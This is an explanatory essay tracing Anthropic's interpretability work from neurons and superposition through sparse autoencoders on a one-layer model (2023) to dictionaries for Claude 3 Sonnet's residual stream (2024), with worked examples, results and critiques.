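# Anthropic's move from sparse autoencoders to cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs, 2023–2026

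## Neurons, features and superposition

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does from the computations inside it, which requires first deciding what to count as a part. The field started with neurons. In October 2023, a research team at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, was instead breaking models down into features of a single layer's activations (the numbers a layer produces on a given input). By March 2025, the team was using features that span many layers. This change may be ordinary progress, with better tools serving the same aim. It may also mean that nobody yet knows what the basic parts of a language model are, in which case the newest unit deserves little more trust than the earlier ones.

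### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector (a list of numbers). After many layers, it produces a score for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this computation in an equivalent form that is easier to reason about, and Anthropic's later work builds on that description.

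The central part of a transformer is the residual stream, a vector at each token position. It starts as the vector for the token. Every layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, so it makes sense to ask how much a given component contributed to something later on. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

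Layers come in blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"). The MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix of weights to get one number per neuron, passes each of those numbers through a nonlinear function, and uses a second matrix to turn the results into a vector that it adds to the stream:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

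The simplest choice for σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron is one hidden unit of this layer, and its output is a single number. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, according to the 2021 paper, the preceding layers have 100 times as many neurons in total as the stream has dimensions.

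Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head has two parts, controlled by different weight matrices. The QK circuit computes the attention pattern, a set of weights over the current position and the earlier ones that determine where the head reads from. The OV circuit reads part of the vector at the positions with high weights and writes a transformed version of it into the current position. Researchers can hold the pattern fixed and study only what moves. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) did this, so it doesn't explain why the model moved that information.

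### Why neurons came first

Neurons were a reasonable place to start because an MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. This singles out the neuron axes and makes training more likely to align concepts with them. Interpretability researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis. The individual entries of the residual stream have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get a model with identical behaviour.

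Studying individual neurons also worked in image models. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, spent thousands of hours studying them, many in the image classifier InceptionV1, and described the results in *Zoom In* (2020). In an early layer they found families of neurons that fire for curves, with each neuron in a family tuned to a different orientation. They gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. I think the last would be the most convincing to a sceptic. They set all the weights by hand according to their understanding of the algorithm, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. In a later layer they found a neuron that detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its field of view with windows at the top.

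This approach was harder to apply to other neurons. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and the researchers could find no subtle property that these share. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and language models have many of them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small model that fires for a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons are hard to interpret individually and harder to interpret in combination. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can tell from the weight which of those matter.

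### Three concepts in two dimensions

The car neuron in InceptionV1 offered a clue to how polysemantic neurons arise. The next layer has no pure car detector, and the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and suggested that the network can save neurons this way because cars and dogs rarely appear together, so a later layer can still tell which one is present.

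The superposition hypothesis, the general form of this idea, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Each concept then corresponds to a direction in activation space, which need not align with any neuron's axis. The hypothesis is geometrically plausible because, although a space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

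A toy case shows both the trick and its price. Take three concepts, say Korean text, HTTP requests and academic citations, and store them in two dimensions. For three equally important and equally rare concepts the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

- Korean text: (1, 0)
- HTTP request: (−0.5, 0.87)
- citation: (−0.5, −0.87)

Storing an input means multiplying each direction by the strength of its concept and adding the results. Reading a concept back means taking the dot product of the stored vector with that concept's direction, then applying a ReLU. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5, so each active concept disturbs the readings of the other two, an effect called interference.

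| Strengths (Korean, HTTP, citation) | Stored vector | Raw readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one concept is active, it is read exactly, because all the interference is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. When two are equally active, both are read at half strength, and if one is at least twice as strong as the other, the weaker one is read as zero. When all three are equally active, they cancel and all are read as zero. If the two axes are neurons, the first changes for all three concepts, and the second goes up for HTTP requests and down for citations, so neither neuron represents anything a person would name.

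Whether superposition is worthwhile depends on how often concepts appear in the same input. If each concept is present independently in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them contain more than one. If each is present in half of inputs, that share rises to more than half. Superposition should therefore appear when concepts are sparse, meaning rarely active.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested that prediction by training tiny networks on artificial data with known features. In one experiment, the network had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were dense, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon.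 Neighbouring corners of a pentagon overlap positively, and a ReLU alone cannot remove this interference, so the trained networks added a negative bias to cut off small outputs and lengthened the feature directions to compensate. The same network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

MLP layers compute with concepts as well as storing them. Elhage and colleagues also trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. With dense inputs, each neuron represented one feature. As the inputs became sparser, a few neurons became polysemantic, then most, then all, but the network still computed useful approximations. This led the researchers to suggest that real networks are in effect noisy simulations of much larger, sparser networks in which every feature has its own neuron.

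### A hypothesis that most people accepted

By 2023 interpretability researchers widely accepted superposition as the explanation for polysemantic neurons. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI had reproduced parts of the toy-model results, and more than one group was building methods that assumed superposition. For real language models, though, the evidence was indirect. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 rises with depth, as the theory predicts if deeper layers represent rarer concepts. This supported the theory, but much of the remaining evidence was the existence of polysemantic neurons, which the hypothesis was meant to explain.

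Polysemantic neurons can also have causes other than superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition, even allowing only one active neuron at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explained this with a model that has a single neuron, which either fires or does not. The model must predict the next token from four equally likely and mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which calls for a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though the model has no superposition.

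Polysemantic neurons can also arise more simply. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that even when feature directions are perpendicular and no more numerous than the dimensions, rotating them away from the neuron axes makes neurons polysemantic. They therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions, without reference to neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, challenge the case against using neurons as the unit of analysis.

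In 2023, polysemanticity had been observed directly and was a reason to stop interpreting neurons one at a time. Superposition was a separate claim that had not been directly observed, and it gave researchers a reason to look for more units than there are neurons.

### Features first, then circuits

The team's general plan predated its doubts about neurons. Olah and colleagues had proposed in 2020 that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and that weights connect features into circuits, small subgraphs that carry out a recognisable algorithm. Chris Olah later moved to Anthropic and took the plan with him. Ameisen and colleagues describe it as a two-step approach of finding the features, which are the interpretable building blocks of the computation, and then describing the circuits through which they interact to produce an output. The features have to come first because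 a weight between two parts means little until one knows what the parts represent.

The 2020 essay already defined a feature as a direction, meaning a linear combination of neurons in a layer, and treated the single neuron as a convenient special case. The definition stayed loose afterwards. Elhage and colleagues considered three versions and provisionally chose properties of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, while warning against early attachment to any definition. The plan therefore allowed for a change of unit. This supports reading the later changes as refinement, but it also makes the plan hard to refute. Olah and colleagues compared the field to the sciences that the historian Thomas Kuhn described as having no paradigm yet, where people disagree even about what the objects of study are.

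Researchers wanted a complete list of a model's features because it would let them begin to argue that certain mechanisms, such as one for deliberate deception, are absent. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) suggested training models without superposition, working out afterwards which directions an ordinary model uses, or combining the two. Bricken and colleagues dropped the first option because of their experiments with one active neuron at a time, which left working out the directions afterwards.

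### Dictionary learning

The mathematical problem of finding those directions has a name, sparse dictionary learning, and a history outside AI. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) traces it to work by Olshausen and Field in 1997. One collects a very large number of activation vectors from the network and looks for a fixed list of directions, the dictionary, such that each vector x is close to a weighted sum of a few of them:

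x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here the d's are the directions, b is a constant offset, and each f is how strongly its feature is active on this input. Most of the f's should be zero. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the dictionary must be overcomplete, meaning it has more directions than the vectors have dimensions. There are then infinitely many ways to write the same vector, and requiring sparsity narrows them down.

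Two numbers describe how well a dictionary works. Reconstruction error is the squared distance between the original vector and the weighted sum, averaged over the data. L0 is the average number of features active per token. In the triangle example, the two neuron axes reconstruct every stored vector with no error, but an HTTP request or a citation needs both axes. If the three concepts occur equally often and one at a time, L0 is about 1.7. The three triangle directions also give zero error, but with an L0 of exactly 1, so the sparser dictionary is the correct one.

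With real activations, there is a tradeoff between reconstruction error and L0, the number of features active per token. Allowing more active features lowers the error, because less of what the layer computed is left out, but it also gives a person a longer list to interpret. An error figure therefore means little unless the L0 is reported with it.

Good values on both measures do not show whether the network uses the directions. The procedure uses only activations, so it could in principle pick up patterns in the training text that play no part in the model's computation. Bricken and colleagues therefore checked separately what each feature does to the output. The right dictionary size is also unknown in advance. For a large model, Elhage and colleagues imagined factoring a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens into something perhaps a thousand times larger. Bricken and colleagues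 also looked for a single score for judging dictionaries. They tried the total information needed to describe the dictionary and the data together, but found that it could favour dictionaries with hundreds of active features per token over sparser ones. In the end they relied on several indicators, including reading through the features to see whether they made sense.

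## October 2023: sparse autoencoders on a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues tried dictionary learning on a very small language model, a transformer with one attention layer, one MLP layer of 512 neurons, and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. The team could already analyse a one-layer transformer without an MLP layer, but adding one produced what they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". They trained the model on 100 billion tokens, a lot for its size, because they guessed that long training would give cleaner representations.

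Having only one layer also makes a feature's effects on the output easy to calculate. Apart from a rescaling, only linear steps separate the MLP layer from the scores for the next token (the logits). Multiplying a feature's direction by the matrices for those steps therefore shows how much the feature raises or lowers each possible next token's score. In a deeper model, later layers would complicate this.

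The team decomposed the MLP activations, which are the 512 neuron outputs after the ReLU and before the second matrix maps them into the residual stream. The team mentioned the residual stream as another possible target, and researchers outside Anthropic were already using it. Anthropic's main results on the residual stream came in 2024.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. This one has a single hidden layer, and each hidden unit is one feature. For an activation vector x, it computes:

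- centred input: x̄ = x − b_d
- feature activations: f = ReLU(W_e x̄ + b_e)
- reconstruction: x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder matrix W_e has one row per feature. The dot product of that row with the centred input measures how strongly the input points towards the feature. A negative entry in the bias b_e sets a threshold, and the ReLU outputs zero for any dot product below that threshold. The columns of the decoder matrix W_d are the dictionary's directions, and b_d is the constant offset.

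Training minimises the average over the data of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ. The researchers want a small L0, but L0 is a count that changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training, and they use the sum as a workable substitute. Each decoder column must have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the output by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to match.

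The hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, so without the sparsity penalty the autoencoder could give each neuron its own hidden unit and copy the input perfectly. The hidden units would then be as hard to interpret as the original neurons.

The triangle of three concepts from the previous section gives a small example, with directions (1, 0) for Korean text, (−0.5, 0.87) for HTTP requests and (−0.5, −0.87) for citations. Suppose the encoder uses the same three directions, every encoder bias is −0.1, λ is 0.2, and b_d is (1, 1). The two neurons output x = (2, 1.2). Subtracting b_d leaves (1, 0.2), which is Korean text at strength 1 plus a little noise in the second neuron.

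| Feature | Dot product | After adding the bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean text | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| HTTP request | −0.33 | −0.43 | 0 |
| Citation | −0.67 | −0.77 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 0.9 × (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (1.9, 1). The squared error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the loss is 0.23. The autoencoder could reduce the error to zero by using the Korean feature at 1.12 and the HTTP feature at 0.23, but the penalty alone would then be 0.27. The loss is lower when it uses one feature and leaves the noise out of the reconstruction.

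The L1 penalty also makes the autoencoder understate the strength of the features it uses. In the example, setting the Korean feature to 1 would give the best fit and reduce the error to 0.04, but it would raise the penalty to 0.2 and the loss to 0.24.

In trained autoencoders, a feature's encoder and decoder directions differ. When features have similar decoder directions, their encoder directions are further apart, which helps the autoencoder distinguish the features when the input is noisy.

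### Training it

The team tried several older and stronger algorithms for dictionary learning but preferred the autoencoder, partly because it scales to very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot access, since finding the sparsest combination exactly is a computationally hard problem that the transformer certainly doesn't solve. An autoencoder has nearly the same structure as an MLP layer and should have similar limits.

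The researchers trained dictionaries of many sizes, from 512 features to 131,072, which is 256 per neuron. Most of the analysis concerns the one with 4,096 features. Each training run used about 8 billion activation vectors over a million steps. Some features stopped firing during training, so at four points the team reset these dead features to match inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Even so, 168 of the 4,096 features never fired on 100 million test tokens. Another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million, and the researchers could make sense of almost none of these. They excluded both groups from further analysis.

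Bricken and colleagues reported that more training data made features subjectively sharper. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of data on three larger language models, using between 5 million and 500 million activation vectors. Reconstruction was nearly as good with far less data as in the 500-million reference, and automated interpretability scores didn't consistently improve with more data. Which features the autoencoders learned depended much more on the amount of data. In one set of runs, the share of features that closely matched a feature in the reference dictionary rose from 2% at 5 million vectors to 29% at 50 million. An autoencoder can thus reconstruct a layer well even though another run would produce a quite different list of features.

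### Rating features against neurons

The main claim of the 2023 paper is that features are easier to interpret than neurons. Adam Jermyn, one of its authors, tested this by rating a random sample of both without being told which was which. For each one, Jermyn wrote down an interpretation and scored it out of 14, based on confidence in the interpretation, how well the activating text and the promoted output tokens each fitted it, and how specific it was.

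The team had learned that many polysemantic neurons seem to represent a single concept when only their most strongly activating examples are examined. They therefore divided each activation range into equal intervals, sampled text from all of them and scored the interpretability of each interval separately. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature interval scored 12.

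The scores came from one rater, who had helped write the rubric. Blinding gave limited protection, because a jumble of unrelated contexts strongly suggests that the unit is a neuron. But the rater's taste is unlikely to explain a gap of 12 points on a 14-point scale.

The automated ratings covered many more units. For each feature, Anthropic's model Claude read 49 text examples with their activation levels and wrote a short explanation. In a new conversation, Claude used only that explanation to predict how strongly the feature would fire on each token of 60 new snippets. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and real activations, and features scored significantly higher than neurons. Claude also used the explanation to judge which output tokens a feature would promote. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

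As a control, the team shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in the transformer, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. The scrambled model's median feature got a higher automated score for its activations than the real model's. Many of the scrambled model's features fire only on one particular token, which makes them trivial to explain. The activation score therefore cannot show on its own that a feature reflects anything the model learned. The other measures did distinguish the two models, as human ratings favoured the trained model and predictions of the scrambled model's output tokens were no better than chance.

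The team also measured how much of the layer's effect the features capture. They compared how much the model's predictions worsened when they replaced the MLP activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and when they set the activations to zero. The 4,096-feature dictionary recovered 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting the next token, and a dictionary with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. These percentages make the method look better than it is, because removing a whole layer is a harsh baseline. The team found that a new transformer trained with a much smaller MLP layer could reach similarly high figures.

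### A feature for Arabic script

The paper examines a few features in detail, chosen because they are easy to check. One responds to Arabic script, which a simple program can recognise from its character codes. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when it is highly active.

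The feature also misses some Arabic text. In a random sample, it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a more specialised feature fired in exactly those places. Researchers later named this pattern feature absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes it as a general feature developing blind spots in cases that more specialised features handle. An inactive general feature is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent, which matters when using features to rule things out.

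To check that the transformer uses the feature, the team subtracted the feature from the activations, and the model got worse at predicting tokens in Arabic script. They also held the feature at its maximum value while the model continued a list of numbers from 1 to 10, and its text changed to match the feature.

No single neuron matched the feature. The neuron whose activity correlated best with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and 27 neurons had weights of at least 0.1 in the feature's direction. An autoencoder trained on a second transformer, with the same design but a different random starting point, contained a very similar feature, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91. Across all features, the median correlation with the closest counterpart in the second model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

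Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the work on another one-layer model and published the code and results in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*. A significant fraction of the features were again interpretable, and 92% had directions spread densely over the neurons. But more than half of the features fired very rarely and had almost the same encoder direction. That direction reappeared with different random seeds, and Nanda could not work out what it meant.

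### What happens when the dictionary grows

The smallest dictionary, with 512 features, has one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 features has three, and the one with 16,384 has many more. The team called this feature splitting.

Of the three base64 features, one fires mainly on letters and another on digits. The digit feature promotes digits in the output much less than the other two do. The tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so the token after a single digit is probably not a digit. The third feature followed no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it responded to a token that encodes six spaces. It fires on base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. The researchers had not been looking for this distinction, which is a point in favour of a method that doesn't require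 them to specify features in advance.

Other cases of feature splitting were more puzzling. In one of the larger dictionaries, over a hundred features respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. Features can also merge as the dictionary gets larger, so splitting does not form a neat tree.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features", which an unlimited dictionary would return, and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser summary of it. They also noted that the L1 penalty might be pushing the autoencoder to fuse separate concepts, which could explain features such as "the" in physics. Suppose that a model represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions. If the dictionary has a separate feature for each, a blue square at strength 1 in both incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature for blue squares reconstructs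 the same vector at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. A large enough dictionary will have room for the combined feature even if the model never uses the combination as a unit. Shi and colleagues likewise argue that feature splitting in general could reflect structure in the model or merely improve the score on the training objective.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested the conjecture on dictionaries of different sizes for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and Google's Gemma 2. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Some features lowered the error because they added information the smaller dictionary lacked, while others raised it because they duplicated information it already had. They then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions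 of the first, and many features split into simpler ones. For example, a feature for Einstein split into features that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that enlarging the dictionary probably won't lead to one correct list of features, and recommended choosing a size to suit the task.

Newer evidence gives the conjecture more support. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that if a model's representations are built from a fixed set of sparse features, larger dictionaries should recover more of them, starting with the most common, provided the sparsity level is right. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. In the dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had a match in every larger dictionary. Some general features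 disappeared as the dictionary grew and returned when it grew further, which simple splitting would not predict.

These results concern embedding models, and the remaining 30% are still unexplained. But the results weaken the view that features are artefacts of the dictionary size a researcher chooses. The disagreement with Leask and colleagues is now largely about whether better-chosen sparsity would stop dictionaries from fusing features like "blue" and "square".

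### What the paper claimed about units

The phrase "true features" suggests more certainty than Bricken and colleagues expressed in 2023. They called features a more monosemantic unit of analysis than neurons, but were agnostic about whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. They did take the similarity between the two transformers as a sign that features exist beyond individual models. They also allowed that some concepts might need several dimensions, in which case no finite list of single directions would describe them uniquely.

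In its announcement, Anthropic presented the paper as evidence that there are better units of analysis than individual neurons. The team wrote that it felt, for the first time, that the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science".

According to the paper, an autoencoder with 100 features per neuron for a single MLP layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters. Many features would be so rare that training it might require a substantial fraction of the language model's own training text, and the whole process could cost more than training the original model. The paper's claim was therefore that a method now existed and would probably work on large models, and that the next obstacle was the engineering needed to build it at that size. Other researchers' work on somewhat larger models and the team's own preliminary results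 gave some support for this. Anthropic tested the method at scale the following year.

*Towards Monosemanticity* lists several scientific questions that were still open. The team had no reliable score for judging dictionaries and described themselves as "wandering in the dark" to some extent. They didn't know how the necessary dictionary size and amount of data would grow with the model. Even with a perfect dictionary, they would still have to turn millions of small facts into an understanding of the whole model. In July 2024, Chris Olah reported very significant progress on superposition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* and named five further hurdles. He also suggested that most features might be too rare for dictionary learning ever to find without a breakthrough in efficiency, which could limit what engineering alone can do.

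### What the features don't explain

An early reader raised a different problem in the online discussion of the paper. The features explain well what the MLP layer did on a given text, since certain features were active because of recognisable properties of the text, and each raised the scores of certain tokens. But they are little help in explaining what one particular neuron did, because each neuron's output is probably a long sum of contributions from many apparently unrelated features.

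The reader didn't regard this as a defect. The rest of the network receives only what the layer adds to the residual stream, so on this view the neuron outputs are an implementation detail, and the added vector would be a better target for the autoencoder. This also makes the many features for "the" less strange, since a feature that fires on "the" in materials science is a sensible way to raise the scores of "magnetic", "coupling" and "electron" together.

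The gap is more serious for anyone who wants to find circuits. The autoencoder's input is the neurons' output after the ReLU, so the MLP layer's nonlinear computation happens before the autoencoder is applied. The encoder then detects the Arabic feature using its own weights, which are not part of the transformer. Bricken and colleagues could say when that feature was active and how it affected the prediction of the next token, but the route from the text to the feature still ran through dozens of polysemantic neurons. In a deep model, where one layer's features have to be used to explain the next layer's, every step of a circuit would pass through neurons in the same way.

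## 2024: the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet

The 2023 results came from a one-layer model, and nobody knew whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would work on a model that people used. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues tried them on Claude 3 Sonnet, the medium-sized model that Anthropic had released that March. Claude 3 Sonnet is now several generations out of date, so the results are a record of what SAEs could do in 2024.

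The team also applied the autoencoder to the residual stream halfway through the model, whereas in 2023 it had decomposed the neuron outputs of an MLP layer. A feature was now part of the accumulated output of the first half of the model, rather than part of one layer's output.

### Why the residual stream

One reason for moving from MLP layers to the residual stream was to reduce computation. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons, and an autoencoder's matrices grow with the length of the vectors it reconstructs.

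Another reason was what the team called cross-layer superposition. Training adjusts all of a model's layers together, and it often makes no difference which layer detects a given concept, so the work can end up spread over several. Suppose layers 17 and 18 each write half of the vector for some concept. An autoencoder trained on layer 17's output gets only half of it. The residual stream after layer 18 contains the whole vector, because each layer adds its output to the stream.

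Using the residual stream only partly avoids the problem of concepts spread over layers. The stream at the midpoint contains nothing that later layers write, so a concept that layers on both sides build together is still incomplete there. Templeton and colleagues considered the problem fundamental and didn't know how to solve it. Ideally they wanted to model each MLP layer from its input to its output, which would show what the layer computes, but they found this especially hard to reconcile with concepts spread over layers. They accepted features that show which concepts are present at the midpoint but not how the model arrived at them. They chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there.

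Since earlier MLP layers write into the stream, the autoencoder might simply have been recovering their neurons. The team compared a random sample of features with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The team also repeated its automated test from 2023 using Claude 3 Opus, a larger model of the same generation, and 100 random features again scored significantly higher than 100 random neurons.

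### Three dictionaries

The team trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. At close to 300 active features per token, a 20-token sentence would have nearly 6,000 feature activations to read through.

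| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Alive | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

A feature counted as dead if it never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. Nearly two thirds of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, and making the dictionary eight times larger produced only about four times as many live features.

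Runs of this size take too much computation to repeat with many different settings, so the team relied on scaling laws, which describe how the best achievable loss changes with the amount of computation. The computation needed to train an autoencoder is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. The team tried many combinations of the two at smaller scales and found that the lowest loss for a given amount of computation fell roughly as a power law. The best number of features and the best number of steps both rose as power laws, with the number of features rising somewhat faster. The team used these trends to choose the number of steps for the 34-million-feature run, and extrapolated a similar trend to narrow down the learning rate.

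Researchers can use scaling laws to minimise the loss, but the laws are only as useful as the loss itself. Templeton and colleagues had found that dictionaries with a lower loss tended to have more interpretable features, but they had no principled way to decide how much reconstruction error to accept for a given gain in sparsity. Anthropic reported in April 2024 that raising the sparsity coefficient λ from 2 to 10 in a four-layer model cut L0 from 82 to 9 and raised the normalised reconstruction error from 10% to 25%. For Sonnet, the team used a coefficient of 5.

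### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature is in the largest dictionary, and its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also fires on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages and on pictures of the bridge, although the team trained the autoencoder only on text.

To test what the feature does, the team clamped it, which means holding its activation at a chosen value while the model runs. At ten times the highest value they had observed, Sonnet began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The team had inferred the feature's meaning from the texts that activate it, and the effect matched that interpretation even in a conversation where the feature had been inactive. This is good evidence that later layers use the direction to represent the same thing. But ten times the maximum is far outside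 the normal range, so the experiment shows little about what the feature does at ordinary strengths.

A feature for errors in code passed more demanding tests. It fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the team clamped it to three times its maximum on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. With a slightly different prompt, the model rewrote the code correctly.

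The team also used features to study the model's intermediate steps. They gave the model the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and measured how much each feature raised the score of "sad" relative to "happy". The two most important features represented wanting to be alone and sadness. This suggests that the model had already partly inferred John's mood by the middle layer, but a dictionary for a single layer cannot show how it got from wanting to be alone to sadness.

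The names of features can also mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an early critique, argues that the bridge feature is usually active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had reported that it activates more weakly on other landmarks and similar bridges. They were not very worried, because the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. That is a fair answer for steering, but less so for anyone who treats an active feature as a sign that the model is thinking about a particular thing.

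The opposite error, where the concept is present but the feature does not activate, was harder to measure. In July 2024, Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet search 160,000 text snippets for the concepts behind four of the features. The search found too few passages about the bridge to measure the error for that feature. For the other three, the team concluded that the short labels did not describe the features perfectly, and found some evidence that several features together represent each broad topic.

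### How the training recipe changed

The 2023 recipe had trouble with large dictionaries, mainly because many features died. Neel Nanda had found an unexplained encoder direction in rarely firing features, and in February 2024 Anthropic traced it to neurons that are weakly active on almost all text. The 2023 encoder subtracted the offset b_d from its input, which left a constant value in the entries for these neurons. When training pushed a feature to fire less, its weights on those entries grew in the direction that lowered its activation. The encoder direction Nanda found was therefore a by-product of the sparsity penalty, which had silenced the features before they learned to represent anything useful.

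By April the encoder no longer subtracted the offset, and the sparsity penalty was different too. The 2023 recipe fixed every decoder direction at length 1. The new one let the lengths vary and multiplied each feature's activation by the length of its direction in the penalty:

λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The team thought this was their most important change. It made a good dictionary easier to find in training, but it didn't affect which dictionary is best. Halving an activation and doubling the length of its direction leaves both the reconstruction and the penalty unchanged, so any dictionary of the new kind can be rewritten with directions of length 1 and the same loss. With the new recipe as a whole, the loss kept falling as dictionaries grew into the millions of features. At large sizes, the old recipe often produced a higher loss, many dead features or many near-copies of the same feature.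 Anthropic had not tested every change separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

The April recipe also simplified training by dropping resampling, the 2023 procedure for resetting dead features, and "ghost grads", an extra training signal for such features. Anthropic had reported in March that several earlier tricks no longer helped after bug fixes and other changes, and by April fewer than 1% of features in its smaller experiments were dead at the end of training. One month later, however, the two larger dictionaries for Sonnet had 35% and 65% dead features.

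The next revisions addressed shrinkage, in which the L1 penalty causes feature strengths to be underestimated. The team's first attempt replaced the sum of activations with a sum of hyperbolic tangents, which rise quickly and then level off. In the later form, a feature at strength 0.1 adds 0.38 times the penalty coefficient to the loss, one at 0.5 adds 0.96 times, and one at 1 or more adds almost exactly the coefficient. The penalty is then close to a count of active features, and lowering a strong feature's activation barely reduces it.

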